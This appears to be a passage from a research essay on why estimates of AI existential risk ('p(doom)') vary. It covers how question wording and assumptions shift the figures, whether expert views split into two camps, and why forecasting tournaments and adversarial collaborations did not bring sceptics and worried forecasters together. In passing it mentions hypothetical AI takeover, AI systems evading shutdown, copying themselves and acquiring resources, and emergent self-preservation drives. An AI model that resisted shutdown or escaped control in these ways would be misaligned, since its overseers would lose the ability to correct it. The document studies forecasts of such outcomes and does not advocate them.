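| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

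When told to assume AGI, superforecasters more than quadrupled their figure, from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the specialists tripled theirs. The superforecasters' figure could rise more because they gave AGI only a 13 percent chance of arriving by 2070. Multiplying 13 percent by 1 percent gives 0.13 percent, reasonably near their overall figure. AGI arriving between 2070 and 2100 could explain some of the difference, and medians of separate questions need not multiply exactly.

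When both groups make this assumption and the forecast period is extended by a century, the ratio between their estimates falls from nearly 9 to about 2. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about whether and when advanced AI will arrive. That is a real disagreement about the world, and it becomes a confusion of wording only when someone compares one person's conditional estimate with another's overall estimate. At most 23 specialists answered these questions, so their medians are rough.

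The tournament had asked about extinction caused by AI, but the closing survey asked for the probability of "human extinction" given AGI, without specifying a cause. Read literally, that includes extinction by nuclear war or plague. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament's medians for extinction from all causes by 2100 were 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts of all kinds, the same figures as in the second row of the table. This may be a coincidence, but some of the fourfold rise could come from the broader wording rather than the assumption about AGI.

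Deriving a conditional estimate from an overall one is riskier still. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a contest essay from May 2023, starts with forecasts from the public prediction site Metaculus. Forecasters there gave a 38 percent chance that the human population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46 percent chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying these gives 17 percent. The essay then divides by a 65 percent chance of AGI by 2070, taken from a separate model, and gets a 26 percent risk given AGI.

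That division assumes that AGI arriving after 2070 would cause no catastrophes. If it would cause any, 26 percent is too high. The division also combines different people's beliefs. Dividing the same 17 percent by the superforecasters' 13 percent chance of AGI would give a conditional probability of more than 130 percent.

How much effort goes into safety is another condition that often goes unstated. A panel of 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe in the five years to 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale. The experts put the chance above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks if everyone carried on as usual, but the same experts put it above 10 percent for only five if governments and companies adopted pragmatic safeguards.

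Surveys that make different assumptions usually differ in other ways too. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) describe a survey at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked attendees for the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was between 40 and 60 percent. In 2023, AI researchers had given a median of 5 percent to the same question without the added assumption. The assumption probably raised the Harvard figure, but people who attend a talk on a book with that title are likely to be worried already, and AI also advanced a great deal between the two surveys. Nobody can say how much of the roughly tenfold difference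 each factor produced.

Nuclear forecasters have no equivalent of the first factor in the product, because nuclear weapons already exist. Estimates for natural pandemics also need no assumption about new technology, but estimates for engineered ones do.

### The cause

If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a virus that killed two billion people, one forecaster might count this under AI and another under pandemics, and both choices would be reasonable. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with a strong record, ran into this problem when estimating several possible precursors of existential risk side by side. According to a comment on the estimates, it is unclear whether wars caused by AI belong in the AI row.

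Assuming AGI by 2070, the 2023 contest essay puts the chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control over an AI system at 5.7 percent. Other AI-related routes, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely, add 6.0 percent. The essay's p(doom) is therefore either 5.7 or 11.7 percent, depending on whether these other routes count. Some scenarios fit both categories, such as an AI system with goals of its own that corrupts public knowledge until a nuclear war breaks out. The essay's convention is to count these under loss of control.

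Broader definitions can include odd cases. One survey counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this would technically include a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without AGI, if a well-behaved AGI would have prevented it.

This ambiguity affects the nuclear and pandemic figures just as much, because any scenario that a forecaster moves into the AI category has to come out of another category. Pandemics are also hard to classify because investigators may never establish whether a pathogen came from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. Samotsvety separates biological weapons from unintended biological and chemical disasters. Three forecasters gave 2, 2 and 2.5 percent for weapons, but 10, 2 and 0.8 percent for unintended disasters. The second category is vaguer, which may explain the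 wider spread, but three forecasters are too few to be sure.

### Percentages and odds

The way a question is asked can also change people's answers, even when the outcome, deadline and sample stay the same. In one version of the public survey, the organisers asked for "1-in-X" odds instead of percentages and gave ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

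The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain guess to stay close to the first number that comes to mind. Odds bring lotteries to mind, while everyday percentages nearly always lie between 1 and 100, so the percentage format could raise answers and the odds format could lower them. titotal notes that at least one of the two medians must be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Everyone knows that the population of Tanzania is between a few thousand and a few billion, which limits how far off a guess can be. A very small probability has no such lower limit, so the format of the question can end up setting one.

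The experiment changed the format and added the rare events at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. It does show that a group of people may have no stable estimate of a risk. The ratio between risks was steadier, since the median for AI was two fifths of the median for extinction from all causes when people answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. People seem to have had some idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost no idea how large any of them is.

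A staff member at the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would change an answer by a factor of 600.

A survey's answer format can hide disagreement as well as create it. Kestin and Soares offered seven probability bands, the lowest being "under 5%". Someone who put the risk at 4% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at one in a billion, and both answers would have been counted as 2.5% in the analysis.

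### Holding the question fixed

The same groups in the tournament answered several versions of the question about AI, so their medians give a rough idea of how much spread wording can produce. The table shows the factor by which a group's median rises with each change in wording. The last row uses only the people who answered the closing survey.

| Change to the question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
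|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 instead of by 2050 | 13 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 instead of extinction by 2100 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 4.4 | 3 |

Multiplying the changes together gives a factor of about 300 for superforecasters and 30 for specialists. This is a rough calculation because the changes overlap. A deadline as early as 2030 would have a far larger effect, but few of the well-known p(doom) figures have a deadline that close.

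A factor of 30 is more than enough to cover the differences between Hinton's 10 percent, Hubinger's "over 10 percent" and Amodei's 25 percent, so those three may not disagree at all. Thorstad's one in five million is too low to be explained this way. Multiplying it by the full factor of 300, to allow for its 2070 deadline and narrow outcome, gives 0.006 percent, which is still more than a thousand times lower than 10 percent.

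Either explanation could account for the size of some gaps. In 2022, a group of 13 experienced forecasters outside the tournament gave a 25 percent chance of "misaligned AI takeover by 2100", provided no other catastrophe came first. That is about twelve times the tournament superforecasters' figure for AI catastrophe. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, so part of the gap comes from the difference in outcomes. Only asking both groups the same question would show how large that part is.

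Everyone in the tournament answered the same question, yet the 95th percentile for AI extinction was still 390,000 times the 5th. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report all considered the same event, date and chain of steps, but *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* notes that their estimates differed by about six orders of magnitude. Different questions therefore explain much of the spread among published p(doom) figures, and possibly all of it among the most worried people, but little of the spread within a single survey.

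Even the tournament's questions had a few ambiguities. Its AI question covered extinction that AI would "cause", and its nuclear question covered "incidents involving nuclear weapons", so a nuclear war started by an AI system would fit both. Tighter wording may not help much. In the 2026 survey, forecasters considered catastrophes *directly* caused by AI and still disagreed about how to separate AI's role from other causes. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI routes as substantial, separate risks.

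The tournament's extinction question can miss slow disasters because it has a deadline. If AI systems took irreversible control in 2090 and the last humans died in 2110, the correct answer would be no. A participant who expected this outcome should have given a very low probability, and would look like an optimist in the results.

Some participants also read the questions carelessly. One complained afterwards that others had given low-effort answers, including higher probabilities for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050, which can't be right. Such mistakes could widen the range at its extremes. But people could make them just as easily on the nuclear questions, where the middle 90 percent of answers covered a much narrower range.

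## Do the estimates fall into two opposed groups or along one continuous range?

Much of the disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question. There is only weak evidence that estimates cluster around one low number and one high number, with few in between. There is somewhat better, though still modest, evidence that people hold two opposed views of what AI is, whatever numbers they give. Either pattern would fit the popular explanation that people belong to one of two camps, who call each other "doomers" and "accelerationists" in online arguments.

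### What two groups would look like

A distribution is bimodal if it has two peaks with a dip between them. Two groups can have different averages without producing two peaks. Men are taller than women on average, for example, but the two groups overlap so much that a chart of all adults' heights has one broad hump. When two bell curves of equal size and width are combined, the result has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

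The simplest way to check for two groups is to plot the answers and look for a range between them that few people chose. Analysts can also test whether a mixture of two bell curves fits the answers much better than a single one. But the mixture can fit better even when there is only one group, if the answers are skewed, because two curves follow a long tail more closely than one does. The dip test measures how far the answers depart from the closest distribution with a single peak, and how often chance alone would produce a departure that large. If that probability is below 5 percent, statisticians usually reject the single peak. Nobody seems to have published a dip test or a fitted mixture for any of the surveys below.

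The number of peaks can also depend on the scale. Suppose people's base-ten log-odds follow one bell curve centred on even odds, with a standard deviation of 1. The same answers have two peaks when plotted as percentages, near 0.5 and 99.5 percent. This is because going from 50 to 91 percent is the same distance in log-odds as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, so the answers crowd together at both ends of a percentage chart. An empty gap between answers is better evidence of two groups, because it stays empty on any scale.

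### False signs of two groups

Organisers can create two groups by choosing participants for their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people recruited because they disagreed. The gap between the two groups' estimates, 20 and 0.12 percent, is therefore not evidence of how many people hold views in between.

Lists of famous people's estimates have a similar problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) tabulates nine well-known estimates, from under 0.01 percent for LeCun to over 95 percent for the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. None falls between the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and 10 percent, a gap that would suggest two groups, but the median AI researcher's answer in 2023 was 5 percent, near the middle of that gap.

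People's preference for round numbers can also produce peaks at 0, 5, 10 and 50 percent, even when their views vary smoothly. Someone who thinks the risk is between 3 and 8 percent will probably write 5, and someone with no idea may write 50. The dip test assumes that answers can take any value, so it can wrongly reject a single peak when many people choose the same few numbers.

A peak near zero on a percentage chart is not reliable evidence of a separate group, because it can disappear when the same estimates are plotted on a log scale. This happened with the superforecasters' estimates from the 2022 tournament.

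### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The largest sample comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The researchers asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no deadline. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the same answers, with the middle 90 percent running from 0 to 70 percent.

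A mean three times the median shows that a minority gave much higher answers than the rest, but not that the minority is a separate group. If five sixths of researchers had answered 5 percent and one sixth 70 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean about 16 percent. A single bell curve in log-odds, centred on 5 percent with a standard deviation of 1, would give nearly the same figures.

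| | Single bell curve | Actual answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.1% | 0% |
| 95th percentile | 70% | 70% |
| Mean | 15.5% | 16.2% |
| Standard deviation | 22 points | 23 points |
| Share answering 10% or more | 37% | 47% |

The curve had to match the median and the 95th percentile, because those set its centre and width, but its mean and standard deviation could have been quite different. Rounding probably explains part of the mismatch in the last row. If everyone whose estimate was between 7.5 and 10 percent had written 10, the curve's share would rise to about 43 percent.

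The last row also counts against two well-separated groups, which would leave few answers in the middle. In that row, 47 percent of researchers answered 10 percent or more and only about 5 percent answered above 70 percent, so roughly two fifths answered between 10 and 70 percent.

Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines came to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the latter. About 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Roughly half the people in each camp seemed to take the opposite extreme seriously. Nearly half of the optimists gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave the best outcome at least that much.

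Their views on how fast AI should develop also had a single peak, with more people in the middle than two opposed groups would have left. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 5 percent chose much slower, 30 percent somewhat slower, 27 percent the current speed, 23 percent somewhat faster and 16 percent much faster.

A yes-or-no question can make a similar community look split because it allows only two answers, whatever people think. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, who study language with computers. About 36 percent agreed, and 64 percent disagreed, that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

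There may still be a growing minority of very worried researchers. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), by AI Impacts, the group that runs these surveys, reports that the share giving the worst outcome at least a 50 percent chance rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. But the mean probability of that outcome fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, so the trend was not steady.

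No newer round of the survey seems to be available. AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent surveys in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that results from 2024 should be out soon. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. The best evidence on how expert opinion is distributed is therefore three years old, and AI has advanced enough since then that the distribution may have changed.

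### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) makes the most direct case for two groups. Field concludes that some AI experts see AI as a controllable tool, while others see it as an uncontrollable agent. The paper's survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had taken the statements from objections that AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews. Field calculated the correlation between each pair of statements, selected the most strongly correlated statements, and drew a line between any two with a correlation of at least 0.25.

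The "tool" view combined the statements that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The "agent" view combined the statements that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in advanced systems and that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

This method groups statements, not people. A single range of attitudes from relaxed to worried would produce the same correlations, just as pupils who do well in mathematics tend to do well in physics without there being two kinds of pupil. A correlation of 0.25 is also weak, since one answer then accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. To find groups of people, Field would have had to sort the respondents by their whole set of answers, which the paper does not do.

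The published figures suggest that many respondents would have been hard to place in either group. About 43 percent agreed with the "tool" belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed with the "agent" belief that researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. The average ratings of the three "tool" statements were close to the midpoint of 3, with standard deviations between 1.07 and 1.32. A sample split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would have had a standard deviation of 2. Two milder groups, at 2 and 4, could still produce figures like Field's, and ruling that out would require the full distribution of answers.

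Field's survey reports no numerical p(doom) estimates, so Growiec and Prettner overstate its findings when they cite it as identifying "two polarized camps", one with a low p(doom) and the other with a high one.

### Does familiarity explain the difference?

Field attributes part of the disagreement to unfamiliarity with AI safety research. About 63 percent of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. The difference was clearer for scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared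 with 41 percent of the others, so most of the less familiar group did not hold this view either.

Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sample included some professional safety researchers, probably only seven or eight judging by Field's percentages and averages. They knew the concepts well and rejected the claim that risks are overstated far more firmly than anyone else, with an average rating of 1.57 against 3.27 for academics. A handful of people like this could produce much of a correlation as weak as −0.23.

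Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. The texts barely changed respondents' views, but a few minutes' reading is a poor test of the effect of real familiarity. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much members of their Harvard audience had heard about AI risk and the estimates they gave before the talk. The audience was already very worried, which would make a link harder to detect, but the result gives little support to the idea that people are sceptical just because they haven't heard the arguments.

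### The most worried respondents

In February 2026, organisers asked people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent.

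The most common answers were between 20 and 29 percent, with a second, smaller cluster at 50 percent and above. Nine people, or 15 percent, answered 70 percent or more. Of the surveys discussed here, this one comes closest to having two peaks. But it had only 59 respondents, so a few people choosing 50 because it is a round number could have created the second peak.

Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence. Another put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. People who expect the same future could therefore give answers that fall into two clusters because they define the word differently. The question covered every cause of disaster, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with AI.

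The leaders who expected AI to match human workers sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected timing did not clearly separate them into groups either.

Nobody at the summit answered below 5 percent, which was the median answer among AI researchers in 2023. Pooling the leaders' answers with those of a panel of superforecasters might well produce two peaks, but only because both groups are unusual and the people in between were not asked. Even among people who worry about existential risk, the summit covered a limited range of opinion. Commenters complained that the guest list favoured one school of thought, and one commenter named five others.

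Some estimates do seem to cluster by workplace. *Existential risk from AI survey results* presents the 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk. A commenter there had correctly predicted that people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Soares now leads, would give much higher estimates than everyone else. Colleagues may persuade one another, or the institute may attract people who already agree with it.

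The estimates from AI specialists in the 2022 tournament show no such clustering and, apart from two very low ones, were spread fairly evenly. The main range contains only 27 people's estimates, which is too few to rule out a shallow dip but enough to rule out a wide gap.

The tournament's specialists and superforecasters gave estimates too close together to form two peaks. Their median estimates for AI extinction, 3 and 0.38 percent, differ by 0.9 orders of magnitude. The middle 90 percent of all participants' answers covered 5.6 orders of magnitude, which would imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude if the answers followed a bell curve. The two medians are thus about half a standard deviation apart, and two peaks would require a gap of more than two standard deviations.

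### People who fear AI tend to fear other disasters

Some of the disagreement may not be specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the tournament's risk estimates were "highly correlated across topics", though its announcement gives no figures. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons.

Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent from AI and 1 percent from nuclear war, and another puts them at 0.1 and 0.01 percent. Both think AI is ten times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and their estimates differ by the same factor of 100 for each risk. A survey about AI alone would make them look like members of opposed camps.

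Temperament could explain this. A commenter on the institute's announcement guessed that some people have a strong general sense that the world is dangerous, and proposed giving forecasters a personality test, which nobody seems to have done. Habits with numbers could also explain it. Someone who writes every remote chance as 1 percent will give higher estimates for all risks than someone who writes one in a million, even if both feel equally safe.

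People could also have good reasons to give high estimates for every kind of disaster. Someone who thinks civilization is fragile should worry more about all of them, and so should someone who expects AI to help people make pathogens or start wars.

The same participants' estimates varied more for AI than for nuclear war, so a general disposition cannot explain all of the spread, and something specific to AI must add to it.

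In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute divided each person's estimate of an AI catastrophe by the same person's estimate of a catastrophe from any cause. Someone who is pessimistic about everything will give high figures for both, so the ratio largely removes general pessimism. The median expert attributed about 67 percent of the total risk to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and about 30 percent if it progresses slowly. If experts held two opposed views of AI in particular, their individual shares should cluster around two values. The institute's summary gives only the medians, so it doesn't show whether they do.

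### Opposed views can produce similar numbers

Sharply opposed views of AI need not produce sharply opposed estimates of catastrophe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' public statements into three positions. Under the extinction doctrine, people will lose control of superintelligent AI. Under the dominance doctrine, its makers will keep control and use it to overpower everyone else. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without becoming powerful enough for either of those outcomes.

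Believers in dominance and replacement disagree about how powerful AI will become, but both can give a low probability of extinction. Many experts hedge between positions. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei in support of the dominance doctrine, but he still sees a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

People can also reach similar middling estimates from different assumptions. Growiec and Prettner calculate p(doom) from four probabilities: that AI able to do all human work arrives, that it takes over the important decisions, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that, if they are right at first, they later go wrong and can't be corrected. Someone who puts all four at 50 percent gets a p(doom) of 19 percent. Someone who is certain such AI will arrive but puts the other three at 30, 30 and 50 percent gets 20 percent.

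The case for two groups therefore rests mainly on the beliefs that Field found to go together and the high answers from one institute. The estimates themselves fit one wide range better, with many people in the middle and a long tail of very worried people. The individual answers from 2023 are public, as Kauk notes, so anyone could run a dip test on them if they could handle the zeros and round numbers.

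## Why did months of argument not bring the two sides together?

If people's estimates differ only because each person knows different things, talking should bring them closer. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a strict version of this, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises. Suppose two rational people start from the same prior, the probability they would give before seeing any evidence. If their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be identical.

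The same paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. If one person starts with a 10 percent estimate of disaster and another with 0.1 percent, and both accept that a new observation is ten times as likely if disaster is coming as if it is not, the first moves to 53 percent and the second to 1 percent. Both have multiplied their odds by ten, so the ratio between their odds is unchanged. Argument can remove a disagreement that comes from unshared evidence or bad reasoning, but people with different priors can still disagree after sharing all their evidence and reasoning perfectly.

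### Four months in the tournament

The prizes for persuasion in the 2022 tournament did little to bring experts and superforecasters together. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. A bad forecast for 2100 will probably never embarrass the forecaster the way a bad forecast for 2024 could within two years.

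The participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The difference between their near and distant forecasts can be reasonable, since anyone who fears systems that don't exist yet should expect little harm in the next few years. The overestimates are harder to justify, because the scoring rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

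Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was hype, so he was unprepared to argue with them.

Participants also had practical complaints. McCluskey noticed no experts with substantial knowledge of machine learning, and thought that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. A sceptical participant complained that most of the worried people had only a surface understanding of machine learning. Another described a team in which about a third of the members joined the discussion, and one member believed that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of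 the superforecasters. Participants had already been working for months when the two groups met, and posting on the forum was optional.

These complaints are good reasons to call the tournament a poor debate, but they don't fully explain the result on AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, points out that the same participants gave fairly similar answers where they could draw on history, as with natural pandemics and global warming, and disagreed most about things that had never happened. He still thought a couple of months, split with dozens of other questions, was too short for people new to the arguments about AI. When the organisers went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their estimates.

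### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

By then the institute had begun a second study, partly to test these objections. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The study ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants.

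The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction below 1 percent in the tournament and had argued their case well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The sceptics read introductory material on AI risk and questioned specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Everyone debated on a forum, and each participant had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

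The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this more narrowly than Ord does, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a permanent AI dictatorship over a large and prosperous population would not count. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
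| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Eight weeks of argument reduced the ratio between the two medians from 250 to about 170, and the debate itself probably caused little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three said governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously than they had expected. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one had moved some probability to AI takeovers that fall short of existential catastrophe. The sixth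 gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five estimates went up and four went down, not counting one that corrected a typing error.

The groups were slightly closer than their medians suggest. By the end, the most worried sceptic estimated the risk at 2 percent, and the least worried member of the concerned group estimated it at 2.4 percent.

The two sides seem to have understood each other. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, both groups produced much the same lists. The concerned participants could explain that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and the sceptics that progress had been faster than expected and that competition might make AI companies careless. Being able to list an argument is fairly weak evidence of understanding it, though, and some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

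Ezra Karger says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and that there is no evidence 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. There is no evidence against it either, but people in other fields also often finish adversarial collaborations with their beliefs unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers asked scholars whether their own collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34 percent described a change, 24 percent described none and 41 percent said it was complicated.

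### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts and four for longer study. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and what they would then think of the risk. Their estimate after a "no" follows from these:

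P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

This equation limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A sceptic at 0.1 percent cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10 percent chance of news that would raise the estimate to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is 0.1 percent.

The question that would do most to bring the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

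| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A "yes" would widen the gap between the two in percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. A "no" would narrow it, because several more years without these abilities would reassure Yael. Weighting the two answers by their likelihood, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to close about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 23.

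However, Blake moves unusually little for a sceptic. After a "yes", the median sceptic would go from 0.1 to 1 percent, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25 percent. The concerned estimate would fall from 250 times the sceptical one to 25 times, even though the gap in percentage points would only shrink from 24.9 to 24. But the median sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1 percent chance.

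Newsworthy events often made little difference to the forecasts. Neither group's median would move if the US economy grew by 4 percent a year until 2030, or if the US government made companies test AI systems before release. On whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems, the sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group (20 percent against 10), and a "yes" would have left the medians at 0.12 and 20 percent. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. If those results meet the terms of the question, they should have barely affected this dispute, even though they were one of the biggest surprises in recent AI progress.

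Each group would be swayed most by people like themselves changing their minds. If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median would fall to 6 percent, but the sceptics' median would not change. If the typical superforecaster from the tournament raised their estimate to at least 5 percent, the sceptics' median would rise to 1 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, since a trusted person who changes their mind has probably learned something new. But sceptics are also ignoring much of what the other side's specialists conclude, and Aumann's proof requires each person to take the other's judgment seriously.

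Alexander trusted the tournament's results enough to lower his estimate of the risk of AI extinction from 33 percent to between 20 and 25 percent. He went no lower because the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, seemed weak to him.

### Different expectations about time

The table of medians suggests that much of the dispute is about when AI will become dangerous. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all mental work by 2100. But the sceptics expected humans to remain the main force in the world for some 350 years after that, while the concerned group expected humans to lose that position by 2045. The two groups gave similar probabilities that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives miserable within a thousand years.

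A low estimate for this century is compatible with a high one for the millennium. If the sceptics' 30 percent were spread over the millennium at a constant yearly rate, the risk before 2100 would be only about 2.7 percent, even for this broad set of outcomes. Several sceptics didn't find their own figures reassuring, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The agreement over a thousand years is weaker evidence than the disagreement over this century. Most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years, so nobody knows whether anyone can forecast the year 3000. The list of bad outcomes is also so broad that the two groups may have had different futures in mind. The study doesn't adequately explain the sceptics' 350-year delay. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many less common tasks would still require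 people.

When the date stayed at 2100 but the question became whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity, the ratio between the groups' medians fell to 32, so part of the original dispute was about whether anyone would survive. But the gap between the medians grew from 20 to 31 percentage points, so the groups clearly disagree about more than that.

The two groups gave different dates because they had different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents, and argued that AI could do the same to humans. Both observations are true, but the groups disagree about which is the better guide to AI, and evidence about the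 latest AI model does little to settle that.

The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Both groups thought there was a 5 percent chance that researchers would find a convincing theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median estimate from 25 to 2 percent but leave the sceptics' median unchanged.

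Personality may also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines. Some early readers of its report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

### Can track records decide?

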